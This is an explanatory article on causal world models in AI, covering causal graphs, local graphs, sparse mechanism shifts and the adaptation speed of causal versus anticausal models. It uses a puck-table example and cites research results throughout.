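# Causal world models and adaptation to changed environments: the argument and the evidence

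## What are a world model, a causal graph and a changed environment?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an agent's action. The agent can use it to test actions before taking them. Control engineers have used predictive models this way since the 1960s, according to *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), but mostly derived them by hand from the laws of physics. The newer practice is to train a neural network on recorded experience.

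A trained model fits the environment it learned from, but that environment can change. For example, a floor gets wet, a robot picks up a heavier load, or a car enters a country where traffic drives on the other side of the road. Some researchers argue that a world model adapts better to such changes if its internal structure matches the causal structure of the environment. The model would then consist of many small rules, each with few inputs, so that when a change makes one rule wrong, the others remain usable.

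### Planning with a world model

Suppose three pucks, one red, one blue and one green, slide on a table, and an agent pushes them with a stick. The state of this small environment is the position and velocity of every puck. An action is one push, with a place, a direction and a force. A world model of the table is a transition function,

p(next state | state, action),

which assigns a probability to each state the table might be in a moment later. Feed the prediction back in with another push and the model yields the moment after that. A chain of such predictions is a rollout. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, hold that a world model differs from any other predictor in that its forecasts depend on the agent's action, chain together over many steps, and serve a decision. Most systems receive camera images instead of coordinates, so an encoder, a network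 that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, comes first, and the model predicts those numbers.

To plan, the agent compares rollouts. Suppose it wants the green puck in a corner. It generates many sequences of pushes, runs each through the model, and scores it by the puck's final distance from the corner. In model-predictive control, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the agent then carries out only the first push of the best sequence, observes the table again and makes a new plan. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so a common shortcut is the cross-entropy method. The agent samples sequences at random, keeps the best few, centres the next round of sampling on those, and repeats. The experiments in *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a world model trained from pixels, use 300 sequences per round and 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts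 for one plan. Even then, the search is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

Errors compound along a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one. Frequent replanning limits the damage, but it does less to prevent a second problem that Zidan and colleagues describe. Optimising against a model can exploit the model's mistakes, so a sequence of pushes may score well because the model is wrong about it. Other agents, of which the Dreamer family is the best known, use rollouts to train a policy, a direct rule from state to action, and then act without search. They depend just as heavily on the quality of the model.

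### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

The state of the table consists of one variable per puck. The parents of a variable are the variables that directly influence it. The parents of the blue puck's next state are its current state, the agent's push, and the current states of the other two pucks, since either puck might hit it. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each parent to its child. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, give an exact test for drawing an arrow from one variable to another. There must be at least one setting of all the other variables in which changing the first variable changes the second. Indirect effects do not count, so if the red puck hits the blue puck and the blue puck later hits the green one, that chain alone does not justify an arrow from red to green.

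The rule that produces a variable from its parents is its mechanism. The blue puck's mechanism covers how it slides, how friction slows it and how it rebounds. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write a mechanism as an assignment, X := f(parents, noise), where the noise stands for whatever the parents leave unexplained. If the noise in each mechanism is independent of the noise in the others, the transition function splits into a product, with a prime marking a puck's next state:

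p(next state | state, action) = p(red′ | parents of red′) × p(blue′ | parents of blue′) × p(green′ | parents of green′)

A graph is sparse when each variable has few parents, so each factor in the factorised form has few inputs. A dense model instead uses one network with shared parameters to predict every puck from all the inputs, without learning a graph. It may predict as well as a factorised model when the table is unchanged.

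An intervention replaces one or more factors and leaves the others unchanged. Sticking a felt pad under the blue puck replaces p(blue′ | parents of blue′) with a new factor in which the puck slows down sooner. The red and green factors stay the same, although the green puck may end up somewhere quite different because a slower blue puck might never reach it. Schölkopf and colleagues call this a soft intervention because it alters the mechanism. In their terms, screwing the blue puck to the table would be a hard intervention because it fixes the variable at a constant.

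The agent's pushes are also interventions, but Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, point out that a prediction conditioned on an action gives the effect of that action only if no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose the training data came from a person who pushed harder whenever the table looked damp, and the recorded state leaves out dampness. The model would learn that hard pushes go with short slides. This is true in the recordings, but an agent relying on it would wrongly expect that pushing harder shortens the slide. The problem would not arise if the person had chosen the pushes at random.

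The word "causal" in a model's name often means much less than this. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts video and robot actions. Its causal attention mask, which restricts what the network may use, keeps later stretches of video from influencing earlier ones. *SpriteHand* (2025), which generates video of hands and objects, has a version that is "causal" in the same sense, because each frame draws only on itself and earlier frames. Such a mask makes prediction run forward in time, but it doesn't limit which past objects may influence which future ones, so it doesn't make a model sparse.

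Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "causal" in both senses in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*. They fault models whose frames can draw on later frames, and they also ask whether a video model makes an apple fall because of the scene's physics or because the text prompt mentioned falling. Only the second point concerns cause and effect. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, uses a stricter meaning, which is the relevant one when environments change. It reserves "causal world model" for a model that composes its predictions from mechanisms under intervention, and it treats the causal structure as a hypothesis about which parts of the dynamics stay stable across environments.

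### Global and local graphs

Two balls that can collide influence each other only when they touch, but a global causal graph always includes the arrows between them because it contains every influence that can ever occur. On the puck table, any puck can hit any other, so the global graph is dense, with all nine possible arrows from pucks to pucks and three more from the push. Pitis and colleagues argue that in most practical cases the global graph is full or nearly full, and that splitting the dynamics along it rarely helps.

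Their remedy is the local causal graph, which includes only the influences active in the current state. It is defined for a region of states and actions, and it omits every arrow whose parent makes no difference anywhere in that region once the other parents are known. While the pucks are well apart, each depends on its own past and the push affects at most one of them, so at most four of the twelve arrows remain. When the red and blue pucks touch, an arrow appears in each direction between them, and both arrows disappear when the pucks separate.

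Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) make the same point with two billiard balls in *SPARTAN*, a world model that learns graphs of this kind. They extend it to traffic, where every vehicle can in principle affect every other, but at a given moment one car is braking for one other car. *Causal Process Models* (2025) represents a collision slightly differently, with the force as its own node. Arrows run from the two colliding balls to the force and from the force back to both balls, while a third ball elsewhere on the table keeps only the arrow from its own past. In both versions, the model has to work out the graph again at every step, which is harder than learning a single fixed graph.

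### Four kinds of change

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses driving to show the different ways an environment can change. A new city changes the situations a car starts from, weather and light change what its cameras record, and a new road surface changes how it moves. The same three kinds of change apply to the puck table, and we add a fourth.

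The felt pad changes a mechanism. At least one factor is now different, so even a perfect model of the old table makes wrong predictions about the new one.

A change in the mix of states does not alter any transition mechanism. For example, the pucks might be far apart in training but start each later game close together. A model that had learned the collision rule exactly would predict just as well as before, but a real model trained on few collisions may do badly. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, whose altitudes are distributed differently. The joint distribution of altitude and temperature therefore differs between the two countries, but the rule that takes altitude to temperature stays nearly the same.

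The third kind concerns irrelevant objects. For example, someone removes a coin from the edge of the table, where no puck can reach it. A correct graph has no arrow from the coin to a puck, so its predictions don't change. A dense model takes every object as input, including the coin, and may have learned an accidental correlation with it, so removing the coin could change the model's predictions. Lei and colleagues treat such a removal as a special case of intervention that affects only variables with no causal effect on the predicted outcome.

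Last, the appearance may change, as when somebody repaints the pucks. The pucks move as before, but the encoder may now get their positions wrong, and a causal graph over the pucks does not prevent this error.

In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm use a pretrained dense world model to push a box to a target. It succeeded in 86.7% of 30 runs. When a cloth under half of the track made the friction uneven, success fell to 3.3%, or one run. The cloth was visible, so this test changed both the mechanism and the appearance of the scene. A cleaner test used a hidden weight to shift the box's centre of mass without changing how the scene looked, and success fell to zero.

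Changing only the appearance did less harm. In simulation, the model succeeded in 72% of runs after it had adapted to the hidden weight. With new tables, markers, backgrounds or box colours, it succeeded in 54% to 84%, though with 50 runs per condition, some of that spread is due to chance. Because different kinds of change are easily mixed, the *stable-worldmodel* platform of Maes and colleagues lets an experimenter vary colour, shape, mass and friction separately.

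### With new data and without

Zero-shot robustness means maintaining performance after a change without any data from the changed environment. Kirk and colleagues rule out any further training on the test environment. Few-shot adaptation means recovering performance from a small amount of new data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction and puts cases where an agent gets several practice episodes after the change under transfer learning and meta-learning. The distinction is a little blurred in practice because Kirk and colleagues let the agent use its whole history within the current episode, so an agent with a memory could adjust between its first push and its tenth and still count as zero-shot.

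A model can lack zero-shot robustness to a change and still adapt to it. In the robot experiment, the unadapted model had almost no zero-shot robustness to the uneven friction, but after three episodes of pushing (24 camera frames in all), small trainable corrections to the model raised success to 100%.

Neither term settles whether to measure prediction after a change, speed of adaptation to it or quality of plans, and evidence of improvement in one is weak evidence of improvement in the others. Suliga and colleagues also trained corrections on the ordinary box and tested them in simulation on the box with the hidden weight. Those corrections achieved 95.3% of the reduction in prediction error that the properly adapted ones did for the side camera, and 71.7% for the wrist camera. But the robot succeeded in 6% of runs with them, compared with 72% with the adapted ones.

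### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Two ideas connect causal graphs to changed environments, and the 2021 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues gives the standard statement of both. The independent causal mechanisms principle holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". This means that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing some mechanisms gives no information about another. The principle applies only to the mechanisms, so the variables can still depend heavily on each other, as the motions of colliding pucks do.

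The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds a claim about which changes actually happen. The paper proposes that small changes in a distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" when the distribution is split into its causal factors, so they should not usually affect all of those factors at once. Whether a change is sparse depends on how the distribution is split. The joint distribution of altitude and temperature can be written as p(altitude) × p(temperature | altitude), which follows the causal direction, or as p(temperature) × p(altitude | temperature), which reverses it. Both products describe the same data, but between Austria and Switzerland mainly the first factor changes in the causal split, while both factors change in the reversed one. If changes are sparse in this sense, a causal model should need less relearning.

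It was proposed as a hypothesis and remains one. The words "small", "tend to" and "usually" allow for exceptions, and the principle of independent mechanisms does not strictly imply it, because mechanisms that can change separately may still all change together. How sparse a change looks also depends on the choice of variables. For example, a drink spilled across the whole table changes the factor of every puck. If we add a variable for the wetness of the table, as a parent of all three pucks, the same spill changes only the factor for wetness.

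## Why should a sparse causal model need less new data after a change?

If a change alters only one or two mechanisms, a model that stores each mechanism separately should have to relearn only those. Lei and colleagues give the example of driving on the other side of the road, where the position of cars relative to the road's edge changes, but drivers still stop at red lights and keep to their lanes. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much data separate storage saves and whether the causal graph is responsible for the saving.

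### One term per mechanism

A world model that predicts probabilities usually learns by maximising the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. The factorised transition function from the puck table is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(next state | state, action) = log p(red′ | parents of red′) + log p(blue′ | parents of blue′) + log p(green′ | parents of green′)

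If each factor has its own parameters, training splits into three separate problems. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) prove that if a change leaves a mechanism alone, and the model had learned that mechanism correctly and with the right parents, the expected gradient of its parameters on the new data is zero. The expected gradient is the average correction that training would apply, and it is zero because the parameters already maximise the mechanism's own term. After someone sticks a felt pad under the blue puck, training can improve only the blue term.

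The blue puck now hits the green one less often, but this doesn't affect the green term, because a correct rule for the green puck gives the best possible prediction for every setting of its parents, however often each setting occurs. The graph doesn't have to be entirely correct. Bengio and colleagues point out that each further mechanism with the correct parents saves data whenever a change doesn't affect that mechanism.

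In a dense neural network, the prediction error for the blue puck produces gradients on weights that are also used to predict the red and green pucks. Training can therefore make accurate predictions worse, and correcting them takes more data.

The same sum helps locate the change. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) measure a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is how much lower the old model's average log-likelihood is on new data than a perfectly updated model's. The divergence for the whole system is the sum of the divergences for its mechanisms, and an unchanged mechanism contributes zero. An agent can therefore look for the puck whose prediction error differs clearly from its usual level.

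The agent may have to wait for useful data, though, because each contribution is an average over the parent states that occur after the change. It can't learn a puck's new drag while the puck is at rest, and a bouncier puck looks normal until it hits something. The sum also requires the agent to observe every variable. To explain a change in one variable alone, such as the green puck's final position, Budhathoki and colleagues replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time. The effect of each replacement depends on the ones before it, so they average over all possible orders.

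### An example with ten pucks

A larger table with ten pucks has 40 state variables, since each puck has two for position and two for velocity. A linear model predicts each variable's next value as a weighted sum of all 40 current values, plus the effect of the push, which we assume is known. (A linear model cannot represent collisions, so this example only illustrates how many coefficients must be learned.) A dense model has 40 state-to-state coefficients for each predicted variable, or 1,600 in all. If each variable has only five parents, the sparse model has 200.

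A felt pad now adds drag to one puck. This changes the rows for that puck's two velocities, which contain at most 10 coefficients in the sparse model. The learner also has to find out which rows changed. There are 780 ways to choose 2 rows out of 40, so identifying the right pair takes log₂ 780, or about 9.6, bits of information. A learner that knows which rows belong to the same puck needs only 3.3 bits, because it only has to pick one puck out of ten. Either way, the search takes little new data, since every transition provides 40 new measurements.

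Bengio and colleagues justify this counting by noting that the data needed to learn a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. For a linear model fitted by least squares to plenty of noisy data, the extra prediction error is proportional to the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of transitions. Refitting 10 coefficients instead of 1,600 would then need only 1/160 as much data to reach the same accuracy.

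But this compares a sparse learner that locates the change with a dense one that doesn't. The rows of a linear model can be fitted separately even when the model is dense, so the 38 unchanged rows stay at their optimum. A dense learner that detects the two bad rows has to refit only their 80 coefficients. It needs even less data if it assumes that few coefficients changed. Simple drag alters only two, the weight of each velocity on its own previous value, and identifying 2 coefficients out of 1,600 takes about 20 bits.

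Statisticians have methods that exploit sparse changes. *Learning Sparse Structural Changes in High-dimensional Markov Networks* (Liu, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2017) reviews ways to estimate the difference between two networks of interacting variables directly, without first estimating either network. An earlier paper, *Support Consistency of Direct Sparse-Change Learning in Markov Networks* (2014), gives conditions under which the method correctly identifies which edges changed, in terms of the sample sizes, the number of variables and the number of changed edges. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar assumption for decision problems, that two tasks share a common core and differ in only a few entries. In all this work, less data is needed because the change is sparse, even if the graph is dense.

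### Mixed coordinates and low-rank updates

The counts so far also depend on the choice of variables. An encoder trained on camera images might output 40 numbers that each mix the positions and velocities of several pucks. If the mixing is an invertible matrix M, no information is lost, but a change Δ to the grid of coefficients becomes MΔM⁻¹ in the new coordinates, and all 1,600 of its entries can be nonzero.

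Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, study the same problem for models that predict labels. They show that mixing the variables can destroy the sparsity of the best predictor. They also prove that without a sparsity constraint, maximum likelihood gives identical predictions from mixed and unmixed variables, so unmixed variables help only a learner that uses sparsity. In their simulated test, a sparse regression on unmixed variables did best when 5% of the variables mattered and samples were very few. With more samples, all combinations of variables and regression method performed about equally well.

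The drag alters two rows of the matrix, so the change has rank 2, meaning that all its rows are combinations of two of them. Invertible mixing preserves rank, so the change has rank 2 in any coordinates. A 40 × 40 matrix of rank 2 has 2 × (40 + 40 − 2) = 156 free numbers. A dense model can therefore fit the new drag by estimating about 156 numbers, as long as its learner looks for a low-rank correction.

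| What the learner refits | Numbers to estimate | Fewest transitions that could suffice without noise |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dense model | 1,600 | 40 |
| The whole sparse model | 200 | 5 |
| The two changed rows of the dense model | 80 | 40 |
| The two changed rows of the sparse model | 10 | 5 |
| A rank-2 correction to the dense model, in any coordinates | 156 | 40 |

Each transition gives one equation per row, which explains the last column. A row needs at least as many sufficiently varied transitions as it has unknowns, whether that is 40 or 5. A low-rank correction reduces the effect of noise but doesn't lower this minimum, because any of the 40 inputs may matter in mixed coordinates.

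With noisy data, about a factor of 10 of the 160-fold saving comes from making a small update, which requires neither a causal graph nor good variables. The remaining factor of about 16 depends on having the right variables and few parents. These factors come from a linear toy model, but they suggest that comparing a causal model with a fully retrained dense model would overstate the graph's contribution.

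Low-rank updates are also common in practice. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes a trained world model and adds a low-rank correction to the weights of every layer. A second network generates the corrections. Suliga and colleagues likewise froze their robot's world model and trained only low-rank corrections. The corrections transferred poorly between the simulation and the real robot, and each new setting needed its own. A small correction can restore performance without isolating the mechanism that changed.

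### A theorem for the case without new data

Without new data, even a sparse model mispredicts the motion of a puck whose drag has changed. But sparsity might make the model robust to changes that leave the rule unchanged, such as a different mix of states or the removal of an irrelevant object.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a theorem about this case. An input has n features, and a true yes-or-no rule f uses at most k of them. For example, f might determine whether the blue puck will hit a wall within a second. The learner picks any rule h that also uses at most k features and fits all m training examples. The theorem requires

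m ≥ C × (d + k log n) / ε × log(1 / (δε)),

where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the rules are once the k features are fixed, and C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. This holds for the training distribution and for every test distribution that matches it on the features used by f or h. The other features may change in any way at all.

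The term k log n arises because the learner has to find the relevant features. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose k features from n, and the logarithm of nᵏ is k log n. Using natural logarithms, this is about 18 for 5 features out of 40 and about 41 for 5 out of 4,000, so adding thousands of irrelevant features requires little extra data.

Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. So if those features have the same distribution in training and in the test, h and f disagree equally often in both.

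The distributions must match on more than the features that the true rule uses. Let the true rule be f = x₁, and let a second feature x₂ be 0 throughout training. The rule h = x₁ XOR x₂, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, then fits every training example. If x₂ is 1 throughout the test, h is wrong every time, even though x₁ is distributed as before. On the puck table, x₂ could record whether someone has taken away the coin at the edge. A learner allowed two features could choose h, though one restricted to a single feature could not, and the theorem would then give no guarantee for a table without the coin. Sparsity means that at most 2k features have to match, but an agent that doesn't know f can't check all of them.

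The training and test distributions only need to match approximately. If every event that matters in the test was at least one tenth as likely in training, the learner needs about ten times as many examples. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for mixed coordinates, where the rule depends on k combinations of the features instead of k single features. For the broad class of rules they analyse, the bound then includes a term k × n in place of k log n. With k = 5 and n = 40, that term is 200 instead of 18. As in the ten-puck example, sparsity still helps when the coordinates are mixed, but learning takes far fewer examples with good variables.

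The theorem's main limit for changed environments is that it requires f to be the same rule before and after the change. A more general version drops this requirement, but its error bound also includes the smallest combined training and test error that any single sparse rule can achieve. After a large change to the mechanism, that error is large and the bound guarantees little. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show that dense models fail.

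Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the theorem with US census data. They trained a classifier on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of 711 input columns the classifier used. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700, while accuracy on held-out Californians stayed near 87.5%. The number of columns can't explain the whole fall, because accuracy in Texas dropped from 79.0% to 77.3% between the two weakest penalties, even though the classifier used about 701 columns with each. The penalty also limits the size of the coefficients, which probably explains part of the effect.

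### New scenes made of familiar parts

A model whose rules are accurate across the range of inputs seen in training does not need those inputs to occur with the same frequencies after a change. Each rule only needs inputs of a kind seen in training. This gives a second argument for zero-shot robustness, based on recombination.

Suppose three pucks each have 100 possible states. There are then a million possible scenes, and no training set is likely to contain them all. But while the pucks are apart, each one's mechanism takes only that puck's own state as input, so there are only 300 cases to learn. A scene can therefore be new even if the model has seen every local input in it. Collisions add more cases to learn, because each of the three pairs of pucks has 10,000 joint states, which makes 30,000 in total.

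*MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a bound on the data needed. For a table-like model of the full state, the number of samples grows with |S|²|A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If the dynamics split into k mechanisms within each local region, it grows roughly with the k-th root of that quantity, multiplied by k² and by a factor that increases with the number of regions. For large problems, the model needs far fewer samples than there are combinations of state and action, so it must be predicting outcomes for some combinations it has never seen. The bound assumes that the learner knows the local graphs and that the data covers the local cases evenly. The number of regions is also likely to grow exponentially with the number of mechanisms, which reduces the gain.

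In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give a version for continuous states. It assumes the model has learned the right sparse mechanisms for each regime, such as free motion or contact, and correctly identifies which one applies. If every local input in the test lies within the range covered in training, the error on a new combination is at most √(ε₁² + … + ε_K²), where ε_k is the worst error of mechanism k within its training range. They call this an illustrative sufficient condition and don't claim that models can learn such mechanisms from expert recordings alone.

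Their experiments show how hard the recombination is in practice. They trained models on recordings of one task and tested them on new goals, keeping the physics and the range of each factor the same. To rule out vision errors, they gave some models the true state instead of images. A transformer given the true state succeeded in 92.7% of runs on the original task of pushing a T-shaped block. It succeeded in 100% when the new goal was to avoid the block, but in only 70.7% on a stacking variant that involved contact. Its short-range prediction error on that variant was 476 times as high as on the original task, where the error was tiny. On a peg task, success fell from 74% for inserting the peg to 16.7% for extracting it.

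These models were dense, so their failures do not count against the argument for sparse ones. They do show that a dense model given the right variables can still fail to recombine what it has learned. A sparse model might also fail on the contact tasks, because a new kind of contact can combine position and push in a way that is new even locally.

### What the argument needs

The case for sparse causal models rests on six premises. Some of them can fail while the others hold.

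1. The model has suitable variables. Each mechanism must correspond to a separate part of the model, and the encoder must still report the variables correctly after the change.

2. The graph is sparse, at least locally. In the ten-puck example, having few parents reduces the refit from 80 coefficients to 10.

3. The change is sparse. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a reason to expect this, using a child who sets the starting position of a ball and a light barrier that measures its speed. Replacing the child changes the distribution of positions, and shifting the barrier changes the rule from position to measured speed. Each takes one action. To change the distribution of speeds without changing the distribution of positions given speed, someone would have to do both and tune them against each other. This explains why a single action tends to be sparse in the causal factorisation,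 but how often real changes are that simple is a matter for measurement.

4. The structure is learnable. In a world model, time fixes the direction of arrows from one state to the next, but the learner still has to find out which arrows exist. Changes in the training data can help. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, score candidate graphs by how few mechanisms change between environments, and prove that this finds the true graph with high probability if changes are sparse. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, show that for two variables it can be enough if only the cause's distribution varies, or only the mechanism. Recordings of experts can make learning harder. In the block-pushing data, the expert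 usually heads for the block, so a model can predict the motion while ignoring the action. When Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed and swapped in other actions, the model responded less in the regions where the expert's behaviour was most one-sided.

5. The learner updates locally. The gradient on an unchanged mechanism is zero only on average, and a small batch of data still produces random gradients. Some optimisers rescale each gradient by its recent size, including RMSprop, which Bengio and colleagues used. They can turn this noise into full-sized steps, so a learner may have to freeze the unchanged mechanisms explicitly. Even with local updates, the correct causal model doesn't adapt fastest after every kind of change.

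6. The planner profits from better predictions. Pitis and colleagues point out that several pool balls may be far apart and independent now, but the best shot depends on all their positions because of later collisions. The value of an action can therefore depend on everything even when each step of the dynamics is sparse. Better predictions may also fail to help the planner at all. When Nam and colleagues gave a navigation task new routes, the prediction error of one image-generating model fell to about 1% of its original level, yet its planning success dropped from 90% to 73%.

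## Does the model with the right causal direction always adapt fastest?

The model with the right causal direction doesn't always adapt fastest, although there was good reason to expect it to. In 2019, Bengio and colleagues argued that the model with the true causal graph has the fewest parameters to relearn after a sparse change, so it should adapt faster than models with the wrong graph. A learner that doesn't know the graph could then find it by checking which candidate adapts fastest. Later work found that the true model adapts faster after some changes and slower after others. It also showed that the number of parameters to relearn can be a poor guide to how long relearning takes.

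### Finding the cause from the speed of adaptation

Bengio and colleagues started with the simplest case, in which one variable, A, causes another, B, and each has N possible values. Their example is rain (A) and open umbrellas (B). The causal model stores one table for P(A) and another for P(B | A). The anticausal model reverses the arrow, so it stores P(B) and P(A | B). Both can represent every joint distribution of A and B. After long training in one environment, they predict equally well there, so comparing their predictions doesn't reveal which arrow is right.

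Then the climate changes, which alters P(A) but not P(B | A). As with altitude and temperature, the causal model has one table to re-estimate and the anticausal model has two. P(A) has N − 1 free numbers because probabilities sum to 1, while the two anticausal tables together have N² − 1. With ten values per variable, the causal model has 9 numbers to re-estimate and the anticausal model has 99.

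The causal model adapted faster in simulations with ten values, 100 training distributions and 100 changed versions of each. The gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 new examples. It then closed, because both models learn the new distribution with enough data.

The meta-transfer objective turns this early lead into a training signal. The learner keeps one number, γ, and its belief that A causes B is σ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ)). Each episode brings a new change and a handful of examples. Both models start from their trained parameters, predict each example in turn, and update on it afterwards. Let L→ be the product of the probabilities that the causal model gave to the examples, and L← the same product for the anticausal model. The loss for the episode is

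−log[σ(γ) × L→ + (1 − σ(γ)) × L←]

and its gradient with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L→ − log L←. Suppose the learner is undecided, with γ = 0, and the causal model leads by Δ = 2. The gradient is then 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38, so gradient descent raises γ. Over many episodes the belief goes to 1 if the causal model has the higher log-likelihood on average, and to 0 if it doesn't. In experiments with 10 and with 100 values per variable, the belief in the correct arrow rose from 0.5 to about 1 within 500 episodes.

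The objective also helped the learner find the variables themselves. When the learner received two rotated mixtures of A and B, it found an angle that undid the mixing while it learned the causal direction. The learner's encoder had only one adjustable number, so the result is weak evidence about encoders for camera images.

Bengio and colleagues compared adaptation speeds after changing only the distribution of the cause. They conceded that the causal model's advantage would be smaller if P(B | A), the distribution of the effect given the cause, changed instead. In some cases, the model with the wrong causal direction adapts faster.

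### Distance matters more than the number of parameters

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, pointed out a gap in the counting argument. The standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the method both models use to adapt, typically don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. For a model that sees T new examples, one at a time, the guarantee is

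expected error ≤ (δ / a + a × B²) / (2√T)

The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the model's. The constant a sets the size of the learning steps, and B, which is the same for both models, is a limit on the size of the gradient. δ is the squared distance between the old parameters and the nearest ones that fit the new distribution. One parameter that moves by 10 gives δ = 100, while a hundred parameters that each move by 0.1 give δ = 1.

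Both models represent the same distribution before the change, so they start with the same error, and their bounds differ mainly in δ. If each model uses its best step size, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given error is proportional to δ. A model can learn faster than its bound guarantees, but in the simulations, runs with a larger δ tended to have more error after 100 examples.

To compare the distances, Le Priol and colleagues call the cause X and the effect Y, give each K values, and store every distribution as a list of scores. A score is the logarithm of a probability, shifted so that the scores in each list average zero. Their first proposition covers a change in the distribution of the cause:

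δ(anticausal) ≥ K × δ(causal)

The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which log p(x | y) is log p(x) plus log p(y | x) minus a term that doesn't depend on x. Centring the scores removes that term, so a change that shifts the scores of X by some vector shifts the scores in every row of p(x | y) by the same vector. This shift applies once in the causal model but to each of the K rows in the anticausal model, which must also relearn p(y). With K = 20, the causal model has 20 parameters to change and the anticausal model has 20 + 400 = 420. Counting parameters gives a ratio of 21 and the distance argument gives at least 20, so the two arguments agree for this kind of change.

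They disagree when the change affects the effect. Le Priol and colleagues consider a hard intervention, after which Y follows a new distribution and ignores X, as if people opened their umbrellas at random. The causal model has to turn all 20 rows of p(y | x) into the same new row, which involves 400 parameters. The anticausal model has to change all 420 of its own. Counting predicts a near tie with the causal model slightly ahead, but the second proposition gives

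δ(causal) − δ(anticausal) = (K − 1) × (‖s* − c‖² − R²)

Here s* is the list of scores for the new distribution of Y, and c is a point close to the average of the old rows. The causal model has the shorter distance only if s* lies inside a ball of radius R around c. The radius depends on how much the old rows differ in concentration. If some values of the cause almost determine the effect and others leave it highly uncertain, the ball is large. If all the rows are about equally spread out, the ball is small and most changes of this kind favour the model with the wrong causal direction.

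In the extreme case, X and Y were independent even before the change, so R is zero and the anticausal model has the shorter distance whatever the new distribution is. Its table p(x | y) is already right and stays right, so it changes only the 20 scores of p(y). The causal model stores 20 identical rows for Y and has to change all of them, which makes its δ 20 times as large. But if X never influenced Y, the model shouldn't have had an arrow from X to Y. Without that arrow, it would also have had only 20 scores to change.

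Counting parameters also fails for a very sparse change, one that alters p(y | x) for a single value of x, much as a worn patch on a puck table affects how pucks slide in only one place. The causal model has 20 parameters to change and the anticausal model again has 420, yet the formula for the distances gives no reason to expect more than a small difference between them. In simulations, the causal model had no significant advantage. With one of the two ways of generating the data, the only model slightly ahead stored the joint distribution in a single table, with no direction between x and y.

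Some researchers still hold the original intuition despite all this. Reizinger and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2024 that a non-causal factorisation requires fine-tuning the whole model. That is often correct about how many parts of the model change, but it doesn't show which model needs more data.

### When the wrong arrow was faster

For their main simulations, Le Priol and colleagues set K = 20 and drew 100 reference distributions in each of two ways. The "dense" prior draws every row of p(y | x) uniformly from all possible distributions, so most values of the effect keep some probability. The "sparse" prior concentrates each row on a few values. Neither term refers to the number of arrows in a graph. In each run, they then replaced the distribution of the cause or of the effect with a random new one. They tuned each model's step size for the best result after 100 new examples.

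| Reference distributions | Change to the cause | Change to the effect | Average over both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense prior | Causal model much faster | Anticausal model faster | Causal model faster |
| Sparse prior | Causal model slightly faster | No consistent winner | No consistent winner |

The size of the ball explains the middle column. For K = 20, the approximate formula gives an R² of about 2.6 under the dense prior, so new distributions mostly land outside the ball. Under the sparse prior, R² is about 435, which is comparable to the squared distances involved, so either model can adapt faster.

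The last column averages the learning curves from five changes to the cause and five to the effect. Under the dense prior, the causal model's large lead after changes to the cause outweighs its smaller deficit after changes to the effect. Under the sparse prior, changes to the effect produce errors about ten times as large as changes to the cause do, so those errors dominate the average and hide the causal model's small lead after changes to the cause.

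The meta-transfer objective also judges the arrow by an average over changes, so a learner that saw mostly changes to the effect, in a world like the dense prior, would settle on the wrong arrow. Bengio and colleagues also used the dense prior, and adaptation speed worked well as a signal there, but the learner hardly needed it. Under that prior, the direction can usually be inferred even without a change, because the effect's distribution is a mixture of many random rows and so tends to be more even than the cause's. With ten values, a classifier that uses only this clue is wrong about once in a thousand cases.

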